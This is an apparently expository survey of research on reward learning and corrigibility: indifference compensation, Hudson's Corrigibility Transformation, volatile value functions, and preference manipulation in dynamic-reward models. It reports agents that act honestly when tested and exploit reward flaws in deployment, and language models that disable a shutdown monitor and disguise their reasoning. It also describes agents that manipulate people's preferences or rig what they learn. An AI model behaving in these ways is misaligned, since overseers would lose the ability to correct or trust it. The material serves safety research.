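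Langlois and Everitt built a third environment to further distinguish the algorithms. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation, for a reward of 0, and doing it in reality, for a reward of 2. In either place it can exploit a flaw in the reward function to get 1 more. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the episode and the agent gets a reward of −3.

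Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to choose reality and exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable, although they receive the least reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

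A designer can sometimes choose which interventions an agent will ignore. If the learning algorithm records the action the policy chose instead of the one carried out, it treats the intervention as part of how the world works. Q-learning would then learn to leave the whisky alone. This works only if the intervention depends only on the state and the policy's choice there, so it would not work for the supervisor who tests the whole policy in a simulation.

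### Compensating the agent for a change

So far, the agents that judge the future by their present estimate of the reward have accepted correction only when they failed to foresee it. Accepting correction therefore seems to require them to be inconsistent. Armstrong's indifference methods remove this requirement by changing the reward instead of the agent's foresight.

The agent he described in 2015 maximises one utility function before a certain event and another one after it, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gives a version for reinforcement learning. Suppose that the reward function changes from $R$ to $R'$ after step $k$. Let $F_R(h_k)$ be the highest future reward, as measured by $R$, that the agent can expect from the history $h_k$. At the moment of the change, the agent receives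 a compensation of

$$C(h_k) = F_R(h_k) - F_{R'}(h_k)$$

Before the change, the agent expects a total of its rewards so far under $R$, the compensation $C(h_k)$, and $F_{R'}(h_k)$ from maximising the new function. The two $F_{R'}$ terms cancel, leaving the rewards so far plus $F_R(h_k)$, which is what the agent would expect if its reward function weren't going to change. After the change, the agent has already received the compensation and maximises only $R'$.

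This method can repair the announcement example. The robot starts with $\bar R_0$, goes north and cooks, and has earned 0.45. Under $\bar R_0$, its best remaining option is to wash, for 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

| Announcement | Earned so far | Compensation | Future reward under the new function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cook" | 0.45 | 0.15 − 0 = 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 |
| "wash" | 0.45 | 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

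The robot gets 0.60 in either case, the same as if the owner had said nothing, so it has no reason to silence the owner. It is also consistent, because the compensation and the rewards before and after it add up to a fixed score for each complete history, which is all that the proof for $V$ requires. The robot plans from the start to stop if the owner says "cook", and it does.

The repair has limits. The compensated robot accepts correction but never seeks it. It would give up nothing to hear the announcement, while the robot that maximises $V$ would give up 0.05. The compensation also has to use the agent's own probabilities, because otherwise the terms do not cancel from the agent's point of view. Finally, the agent's goals give it no reason to keep the compensation, since, as *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* points out, deleting it would not change the agent's expected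 reward.

The paper's example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone who wears one. If it maximises the sum of its rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Compensation when it moves to the bar cancels what it would gain from the extra wristbands, so it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

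### Goals that accept updates

The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes putting the naive agent's assumption into the reward itself. It converts an arbitrary goal into a corrigible version, which gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels. The method has three parts.

First, each action now includes a choice between accepting and refusing any update that arrives, and refusing costs nothing. An agent that wants to keep its goal then has no reason to do anything more elaborate, such as disabling a switch. Second, the agent becomes myopic, so it cares only about the reward for its present action. That reward is the long-run value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, and the agent receives it whether or not it refuses. Third, it gets a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting:

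$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if the agent accepts updates} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses} \end{cases}$$

$Q$ is the action's long-run value under the original goal. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down, and it can press a button to prevent such requests. Under the original goal, the best option is to go straight ahead and refuse any request. Pressing the button first is worse because it takes time, and going straight ahead while accepting requests is worst. Under the new reward, going straight ahead has the same high value whether the agent accepts or refuses, except that the bonus makes accepting better.

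An agent with this goal has no preferences about its later rewards, so it has no plan to abandon. All of its foresight comes from $Q$, which leaves out only designated updates. Because $Q$ still accounts for anything else that could interfere with the task, such as a bottle of whisky, this method is more selective than the naive agent in what it ignores.

Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal performs the same as one with the original goal until the first update request. The proof requires that agents that act alike get the same results whatever their goals, and that the original goal does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. If an action blocks updates with no downside for the agent, the agent has no reason to avoid it, so designers have to handle this case themselves. An extension is meant to stop the agent from building other agents that resist correction, but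 it assumes that the designers already know which actions would create such agents.

In one of Hudson's gridworlds, an agent should disable an unauthorised shutdown square and leave the authorised one alone. Agents trained on the transformed goal usually did so, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did. In another gridworld, an agent gets a reward for picking any fruit, ripe or unripe, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update. Giving the agent a large reward for being updated worked nearly as well overall as the transformation, but those agents often passed by ripe fruit to get updated.

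Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. They had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their instructions gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about nine times in ten, which is expected because the transformation changes only the response to correction and leaves the original goal alone. Hudson gave the models their goals in the prompt, so the experiment shows how they act on a goal described to them. It is still unknown whether training on the transformed reward would give a language model that goal.

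## Judging each reward by the estimate held when it arrives

An agent that maximises $V_a$ changes the weights on all its rewards whenever it learns something about them. The volatile value function, $V_v$, weighs each reward only once, by the estimate the agent holds when that reward arrives:

$$V_v(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_n, \pi) \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_i)\, R(h_i)$$

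Here $h_i$ is the first $i$ steps of $h_m$. The innermost sum depends only on $h_i$, so we can treat it as a function in its own right:

$$R_\rho(h_i) = \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_i)\, R(h_i)$$

$R_\rho$ maps each history to a number, so it is itself a reward function. $V_v$ is therefore the standard expected value for a single reward function, and it is consistent as long as $\rho$ depends only on the history. $R_\rho$ stays the same throughout the episode because it already specifies the reward at every step after every possible history. $V_a$ uses a similar merged function, $\bar R_n$, but the agent replaces it whenever its estimate changes.

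Past rewards can safely drop out of the sum, as they can for any fixed reward function.

### The robot that keeps changing jobs

Return to the robot with one lever in the west square and the other in the far east square. Under $V_v$, cooking both pizzas pays 1 if the robot is certain at that moment that its job is cooking, but only 1/2 if it still gives the two jobs even odds. Later visits to a lever can't change this. The robot therefore sets its job before each chore:

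| Moves | What the robot does | Reward, with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| E, E | sets its job to cooking | −0.10 |
| W, W, N | goes back and cooks | 0.85 |
| S, W | sets its job to washing | −0.10 |
| E, S | goes back and washes | 0.40 |
| S | stops | 0 |

It is active for nine turns and earns 1.5 − 9/20 = 1.05. Washing first (W, E, S, N, E, E, W, W, N, N) is equally good.

A robot that knew its job could never earn more than 0.95. The volatile robot beats that figure because it gets the full price for the pizzas under $R_c$ and the full price for the mud under $R_w$, although neither candidate pays for both. The other value functions rate its plan much lower:

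| Plan | $V_v$ | $V$ | Total under $R_c$ | Total under $R_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set cooking, cook, set washing, wash, stop | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| cook, wash, stop | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| cook, set cooking, stop | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

Whichever job is the right one, the robot would do better by 0.30 if it ignored the levers and simply did both chores.

The agent never has a reason to abandon its plan, though. After cooking, it can earn another 0.30 by going to the washing lever and washing, or nothing by stopping, so it continues.

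Armstrong calls this agent volatile because it keeps learning and unlearning its reward function before it does any work. It wants its current estimate to be whatever it can easily maximise next. He thinks it is clear that such an agent is not learning a reward function at all, and the table supports him: the robot becomes certain of cooking, then certain of washing, without ever finding evidence that it was wrong. A robot that maximises $V$ also uses the levers to its advantage, but it has to accept one final answer for the whole episode. The volatile robot can pick a different answer for each reward. (The two value functions agree if the agent has no way to shift the average of its later estimates.)

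### What an ordinary learner maximises

A designer can end up with $V_v$ without choosing it. If an ordinary reinforcement learner's reward function changes during the episode, each reward comes from the function in force at the time, and the learner maximises the sum in $V_v$. The standard agent in the rocks and diamonds gridworld, which set both of its reward parameters to 1, maximised this sum.

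Q-learning and Sarsa can maximise $V_v$ directly, which they cannot do for $V$ if the agent can steer $\rho$. Each reward is final as soon as it arrives, so the algorithm can use it immediately. The robot's state still has to record the last lever it visited, but not the running totals.

The choice of algorithm can therefore determine which value function the agent maximises. A planner that relies on its current estimate maximises $V_a$. A program that learns by trial and error goes through many episodes in which the estimate changes, so it learns which changes lead to higher rewards and maximises $V_v$.

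Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are in this position. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. Earlier recommendations partly determine what the user likes.

### People whose preferences change

$V_v$ looks absurd in the robot example because pulling a lever doesn't make it right to want clean floors. But what a person wants may really change from one day to the next, and then each estimate could be correct at the time it is held. Carroll and colleagues study this case with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

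The state in a DR-MDP has two parts. One is the state of the world, $s_t$. The other is the person's cognitive state, $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI's behaviour, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ comes with its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The AI's action can change both parts, according to the probabilities

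$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A person in one cognitive state can judge steps that happen while they are in another. For example, someone may object today to what an AI will do next year, even though they will welcome it by then. To focus on which of these judgements should count, Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every $R_\theta$ and how $\theta$ changes.

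Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| natural | 10 | −100 |
| influenced | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best by both standards, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the episode has three steps. The AI's decision depends on which Bob does the scoring:

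| Each step scored by | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's state at that step (real-time reward) | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's state at the start (initial reward) | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's state at the end (final reward) | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the first exposure earns −100 and every later one earns 100. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns a total of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, so influencing him earns more only if there are at least three steps. Under final reward, influencing him earns more even with one step, because Bob is a conspiracy theorist by the end of that step and rates the exposure at 100.

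Initial reward protects Bob only if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him that way, and if he somehow changed his mind, the AI would change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Maximising initial reward can also drive a person away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to become a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it once he is one. An AI that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his new preferences assign this a reward of −10 per step.

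### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Their baseline is an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing and the person's preferences develop on their own.

| Objective | How it scores the AI's behaviour | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| real-time reward | each step by $\theta_t$, the person's state at that step | rewards the AI for making the person easier to please |
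| final reward | every step by $\theta_H$, the state at the end | the person's earlier views count for nothing |
| initial reward | every step by $\theta_0$, the state at the start | lock-in, and possible misery later |
| natural shifts | each step by the states the person might have been in under inaction | gives no credit for helping the person's preferences to improve |
| constrained real-time | as real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the course of $\theta$ as it would be under inaction | may leave the AI almost nothing to do |
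| myopic | only the present step, by $\theta_t$ | a less capable AI, which can still influence people |
| privileged | every step by one chosen $\theta^*$ | somebody has to choose $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | allows only policies that no $\theta$ ranks below inaction, and picks one that cannot be improved for one $\theta$ without a loss for another | often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD (UD is short for unambiguous desirability) allows some influence. Taylor is stuck deciding whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can encourage either career, and Taylor will end up preferring the one it encourages. But every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD lets the AI encourage either. In Bob's case, ParetoUD only allows the policy of doing nothing.

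The way people give feedback can determine which objective a system ends up with. If a chatbot's users rate each reply as it arrives, and the developers train it to maximise the total over a conversation, the objective resembles real-time reward. If users instead rate the whole conversation once at the end, it resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual training of language models on human ratings is also closest to final reward, because the rater judges a response after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. They admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change.

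### How they match the value functions

Real-time reward corresponds to $V_v$, except in timing. Carroll and colleagues score a step by $\theta_t$, the person's state before the action takes effect. $V_v$ evaluates $\rho$ at $h_i$, which already includes what the agent observed at that step. If that observation showed that Bob had changed, his first exposure would count for 100 instead of −100, and influencing him would be rewarded immediately.

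Initial reward corresponds to a frozen estimate, except that the AI knows $\theta_0$, whereas a frozen estimate may be an average over several candidates. The correspondence also depends on the AI continuing to use $\theta_0$. If it replans at every step and scores each plan by the person's present preferences, it becomes the naive current-RF agent, which maximises $V_a$.

Final reward is the closest to $V$, since both evaluate the whole episode from its end, but the reasons for doing so are very different. Reading $\rho$ at the end makes sense if the agent has been gathering evidence about a fixed reward function, because its last estimate uses the most evidence. Bob has no fixed reward function for the AI to discover, and his last preferences are whatever the AI has made them, so they are not better informed in this way than his earlier ones.

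Real-time, final, initial, natural-shifts and privileged reward all give a fixed score to each complete episode. The proof for the standard expected value therefore covers all five, and an AI could carry out its plans for Bob under any of them without changing its mind, so consistency doesn't help us choose between them. The proof does not cover constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, because they restrict whole policies, and improving a policy on one branch might break the restriction.

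### The case for scoring each moment by its own preferences

If a person's preferences really change during an episode, it is hard to see why the ones they hold at the start or the end should override the ones they hold in the middle. Real-time reward judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Unlike initial reward, it also lets people outgrow their old wishes.

Real-time reward also does fairly well in the examples. Under it, the agent leaves Derek alone because his misery as a poet counts, whereas under initial or final reward the agent pushes him into poetry. Carroll and colleagues assess each objective in five examples. They mark real-time reward as clearly failing only in Bob's case, and initial and final reward as clearly failing in at least two cases each, though they acknowledge that these marks are their own judgements.

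Even the volatile robot behaves sensibly if the levers are in the same rooms as the chores, so that entering a room makes the chore there its job. It cooks, washes and stops, without detours, for a total of 1.5 − 3/20 = 1.35. A robot that maximises $V$ cooks but does not clean up the mud.

The numbers in Bob's case can also describe a different story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while she is tired (−100). Once she has more energy, she wants the nudges (100), even for times when she is tired. Under real-time reward, the AI should nudge her, and many people would agree. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no rule based only on the mathematical structure can recommend nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone, because the two cases have the same structure. Anyone who rejects $V_v$ because of Bob's case therefore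 still has to explain what the AI should do about Diana.

### The reply from manipulation

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result. If the ratings are right, Bob gains more as a conspiracy theorist than he loses by becoming one. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires two contested assumptions: that a person's good is a sum over moments, and that ratings from different cognitive states are on the same scale. If we said that natural Bob should have rated the conspiracy theories far lower because their effects would last so long, influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and each could keep making his ratings more extreme indefinitely.

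Another of their examples does more damage, I think it is fair to say, than Bob's.

 In it, the person's two cognitive states agree about what the AI should do:

| Cognitive state | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| original | 5 | 0 |
| changed | 25 | 20 |

In both states the person prefers the AI to do nothing. Doing nothing for three steps earns 15 in real-time reward. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed person rates everything higher. The AI therefore acts against a preference the person holds throughout. The volatile robot's plan has the same fault, since it is worse than plain cooking and washing under both $R_c$ and $R_w$.

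Cases like Bob's are also likely to be common when an AI plans far ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider deterministic settings with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. They prove that if the best average real-time reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. This is because making the change loses a limited amount of reward once, while the gain grows with every further step.

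The influence can work without persuasion. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whatever task they do most. The player likes delivering plates of soup, but each plate requires three onions, so a player who enjoyed delivering onions would collect more reward. A robot partner that maximises real-time reward could block the plates until the player gives up on delivering soup and learns to like delivering onions.

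Shortening the AI's horizon to two steps or fewer would protect Bob, but it can create other problems. An AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets a higher rating now, even though it makes users think less of later recommendations. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. For example, a recommender may choose each video separately, based on the video's predicted effect on the length of the whole session. If its developers keep retraining the predictor on the results, the system can gradually approach the best long-term policy, much as a reinforcement learner would.

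### Limits on influence

More recent work has looked for something between real-time reward and inaction. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* is among it.

This 2026 survey describes several studies that aim to keep AI systems responsive to gradual changes in norms and expectations instead of tying them to one snapshot of people's preferences. Responsiveness alone is not enough, because $V_v$ is as responsive as a value function can be, yet it gives the AI a reason to cause the changes it responds to.

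In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the DR-MDP and object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable, citing an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. They propose that an AI should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over a whole trajectory, within limits on how it may change that person.

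One of these limits concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Let $D_{\text{coh}}$ measure how strongly these disagree at step $t$. The total over the trajectory must stay below a tolerance:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with the trajectory when they look back on it with their final preferences, $\theta_T$. This has the same weakness as final reward, because it would not protect Bob the conspiracy theorist, who looks back with complete satisfaction.

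Protecting Bob would require a separate limit on how far the AI may shift his preferences or beliefs, which Kanwal and Tran also want. A limit on preferences alone that was strict enough to protect Bob would also rule out nudging Diana, because their numbers are the same. But Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences, and this might distinguish the two cases. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while Diana can come to enjoy exercise without being misled. The AI would then have to tell a changed belief from a changed preference, and Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods of learning rewards from people mix the two.

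## Learning the agent can steer, and learning it cannot

Limits on influence matter because an agent can be consistent and still gain by steering what it learns. For example, the best plan under $V$ for the household robot with the levers is to cook, walk to the cooking lever and stop. The table compares this plan with stopping right after cooking.

| Plan | Total under $R_c$ | Total under $R_w$ | $V$ |
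|---|---|---|---|
| N, S, E, E, E: cook, set the job to cooking, stop | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| N, N: cook, stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The robot chooses the longer plan, which is worse than the shorter one by 0.15 whichever job is the right one, because it adds three active turns without doing any more work. $V$ still ranks it higher because it scores the longer plan by $R_c$ alone and the shorter plan by the average of a good result and a bad one.

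Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy $\pi'$ sacrifices reward with certainty to $\pi$ at a history if, under every candidate reward function, the worst ending $\pi$ can lead to is better than the best ending $\pi'$ can lead to. They attribute the fault to the learning process, not the value function, and define two conditions that a better process could meet.

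### Asking a parent for career advice

A child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor, and decides by asking one parent. That parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function $R_B$ and 1 under the doctor's, $R_D$, whichever parent the child asks. There are four possible environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the father's.

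Let $e_\rho(h_m)$ be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the final estimate:

$$e_\rho(h_m) = \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_m)\, R$$

A learning process is unriggable, given the agent's prior $\xi$ over environments, if at every history $h_n$ the expected result

$$\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_n, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. If there are only two candidates, this means that the agent can't change the probability it expects to give each of them at the end. The estimate itself can still move a great deal, as long as the agent cannot choose a direction for it in advance.

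The stronger condition is that the process only uncovers facts about the environment. Let $\eta(R \mid \mu)$ be the probability that $R$ is the right reward function if the environment is $\mu$. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some $\eta$ for which

$$\rho(R \mid h_m) = \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)\, \eta(R \mid \mu)$$

at every complete history. In other words, the environment settles the reward function, and the agent's estimate reflects only its ignorance about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent that updates by conditioning expects its later beliefs about the environment to average out to its present ones, whatever it plans to do, so its estimate of the reward must average out too.

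The child's rule for learning stays the same throughout, but whether it meets these conditions depends on the prior:

| Prior | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, 1/2 each | even odds | even odds | uninfluenceable |
| all four, 1/4 each | even odds | even odds | unriggable, but influenceable |
| BD for certain | banker | doctor | riggable |

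When the parents are sure to agree, there is a fact the child can discover by asking either one, but when the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing whom to ask.

No $\eta$ fits the child's rule in the middle row, because in BD there is no fact about the right career until the child asks someone. After the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and the child is certain of $R_B$, so $\eta$ would have to give $R_B$ probability 1 in BD. After the father says "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and the child is certain of $R_D$, so $\eta$ would also have to give $R_D$ probability 1 in BD, which is impossible because the two probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

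An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent gains extra knowledge. If a child with the middle prior overhears that the mother will say "banker", asking her now leads to $R_B$ for certain, while asking the father still gives even odds. This makes the process riggable, although neither the parents nor the rule has changed. *Reward function learning* gives this as a reason for wanting the stronger condition.

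### When three of the value functions agree

With an unriggable process, most of the earlier disagreements between value functions disappear. Suppose that $\rho$ doesn't depend on the policy, and that the present estimate always equals the average of the later ones:

$$\rho(R \mid h_n) = \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_n, \pi)\, \rho(R \mid h_m) \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

*Reward function learning* uses these two properties as its definition of unriggable. To compare $V$ with $V_v$, take the reward at a single future step $i$. $V$ weighs it by the final estimate. Group the endings by the history $h_i$ at which the reward arrives:

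$$\sum_{h_i} P(h_i \mid h_n, \pi)\, R(h_i) \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_i, \pi)\, \rho(R \mid h_m)$$

The inner sum is just $\rho(R \mid h_i)$, the weight that $V_v$ uses. So the two value functions agree about every future reward. For a reward that has already arrived, $V$ expects the final weight to be $\rho(R \mid h_n)$, while $V_v$ uses the weight from when it arrived. Both are fixed by now, so the difference is

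$$V(\pi \mid h_n) - V_v(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\rho(R \mid h_n) - \rho(R \mid h_i)\big]\, R(h_i)$$

$V_f$ leaves past rewards out, and with $G_R(h_n)$ again standing for the total so far under $R$,

$$V(\pi \mid h_n) - V_f(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_n)\, G_R(h_n)$$

Neither equation has the policy $\pi$ on its right-hand side, so $V$, $V_f$ and $V_v$ rank the plans in the same order at every history. Since $V$ is consistent over time, so are the other two, and the agent would make the same choices whichever of the three its designer picked. Q-learning and Sarsa, which can't maximise $V$ when the agent can steer $\rho$, can do so here by maximising $V_v$.

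The learning process is unriggable in the variant where the robot's owner is in the far east square and there are no levers. *Reward function learning* presents visiting the owner first as the best plan, but the penalties it states don't support this. Asking and then doing the chore the owner names takes five active turns, for a total of 0.75 or 0.25, which averages 0.50. Doing both chores without asking takes three turns and is worth 0.60. Reducing the penalty per turn wouldn't make asking first better, because both plans earn 0.75 on average before penalties and asking takes two more turns. Asking first would be the better plan if the robot lost more than 0.10 for doing the wrong chore.

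Suppose this robot has cooked and is back in the centre, still with even odds on the two jobs.

| Rest of the plan | $V$ | $V_v$ | $V_f$ | $V_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wash, stop | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| ask the owner, wash only if told to | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.35 |
| visit the owner, stop | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

$V_f$ is lower than $V$ by 0.40 in every row. With the levers, the difference $V - V_f$ at this point was 0.90, 0.40 or −0.10, depending on the plan, and this variation made the robot change its plan. $V$ and $V_v$ are equal here because the estimate hasn't changed yet. If the owner now said "cook", the pizzas would count as 1 in $V$ and still as 1/2 in $V_v$, but the difference would be the same 1/2 under every plan.

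Only the $V_a$ column differs from the others. It matches $V$ for the plans that don't use the owner's answer, but undervalues the plan that does by 0.125. The plans keep the same order here, but they did not when the owner announced the chore after the first move, so an unriggable process doesn't make $V_a$ consistent.

### What an unriggable process rules out

Proposition 6 of the 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues states that if the learning process is unriggable, a policy that maximises $V$ never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy.

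The idea of the proof is to put a marker between the two policies. Suppose that $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ with certainty. For each candidate $R$, pick a number $g(R)$ that is higher than anything $\pi'$ can earn under $R$ and lower than anything $\pi$ can earn. In the simplest case, the agent can't affect the expected final probability $p_R$ of any candidate, so $p_R$ is the same under both policies. Then

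$$V(\pi \mid h_n) > \sum_R p_R\, g(R) > V(\pi' \mid h_n)$$

and $\pi'$ isn't the best policy. For the robot with the levers this argument fails at the middle term. The expected final probability of $R_c$ is 1 if the robot visits the cooking lever and 1/2 if it stops after cooking, so no single set of weights serves both plans.

A riggable process need not do any visible harm. The child who is certain of BD asks the mother and becomes a banker, for a reward of 10, and no other choice would have been better under both candidate reward functions. But a small change in the rewards can make the harm visible. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function, the child still asks her, since 9 is more than the 1 that comes from asking the father, even though asking her is now worse whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor.

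Theorem 7 generalises this. Call it a relabelling when a designer swaps each candidate for some other reward function, in a way that respects averages, and leaves the probabilities alone. A learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its candidates would lead an agent that maximises $V$ to sacrifice reward with certainty. For the child, this one works:

| New reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
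|---|---|---|
| in place of $R_B$ | 1 | 2 |
| in place of $R_D$ | −1 | 0 |

The father's column is higher by 1 in both rows, but the child asks the mother, because asking her selects the first row and scores 1, while asking the father selects the second row and scores 0. The general proof takes the last point in the episode where two actions lead to different expected results, and assigns them rewards in the same pattern. Conversely, no relabelling can make an unriggable process riggable, so Proposition 6 rules out the sacrifice.

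This makes riggability worth testing for even when an agent seems to behave well. Whether the agent wastes reward depends on the particular numbers in its candidate reward functions, which the designers don't yet know.

### Reversing a goal without rigging it

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with its side decided by a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays White and gets a reward if White wins, and if it lands tails, the agent plays Black with the opposite reward. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

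The chance of being rewarded for a White win is 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that has made the swap and gets White is rewarded when White loses. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. This changes which goal goes with which side while leaving the odds of each goal the same, and the definition of unriggable doesn't cover that change.

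In a milder version, the household robot can ask either an adult, who has real wishes about cooking and washing, or an infant, who answers at random. The robot accepts the first answer it hears. The adult and the infant are equally likely to say "cook", so the process is unriggable, and a robot that cares only about finishing quickly will ask whoever is closer.

Theorem 4 may seem to contradict these examples. It states that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of environments is large enough. For the child who considers all four environments equally likely, the counterpart assigns these reward functions:

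| Answers the parents would give | Reward function the environment settles |
|---|---|
| both say banker | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| they disagree | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| both say doctor | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ |

The construction starts from the average of the two candidate rewards. It adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(R_B - R_D)$ for each parent who would say "banker" and subtracts the same amount for each who would say "doctor". If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to favour either career, and the average of the first two rows is $R_B$, as it should be. The contribution of the parent the child didn't ask averages to zero, and this is the step that requires an unriggable process. For longer episodes, the proof repeats the construction one action at a time.

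The proof sometimes also needs environments that can't exist. Suppose the parents write their answers down beforehand, the child chooses a parent, and then both answers are revealed. The child now knows which of the four environments it is in, and BD would have to settle on both banker and doctor. The proof avoids this by adding twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written, with probabilities that cancel out, so the child's predictions stay the same.

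The theorem is therefore about behaviour, and it offers only weak reassurance. The two processes give the same expected reward function, so they also give the same $V$ and the same best policies, and the chess agent would still throw its games. But nobody would say that a child with two parents in favour of banking has a true reward function from which half the doctor's reward is subtracted.

Being uninfluenceable is also not enough to make a process good. A process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is one that finds out what the adult wants and selects the opposite, or one that always defers to the infant. *Reward function learning* warns that designers also have to know exactly what their process leads the agent to learn.

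### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with the gridworld agent that visited its mother before taking the money. From the agent's starting point, the father is one square west, the mother is two squares east, the money (10 under $R_B$) is directly north, and the stethoscope (1 under $R_D$) is directly south. Every turn gives a reward of −0.1 under both reward functions, including the turn that reaches the money or the stethoscope. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. Until then, the agent assigns each candidate a probability of 1/2, even if it could predict the parent's answer.

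They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is the one it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. This policy was to go straight east to the mother, so for this agent the right career is the one the mother would name. They also used her answer to calculate the true rewards. Both agents learned by Q-learning, in episodes of at most ten steps, with 1,000 runs for each setup.

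| Prior | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD for certain (riggable) | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD for certain (riggable) | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four equally likely (unriggable) | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
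| BB or DD (uninfluenceable) | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

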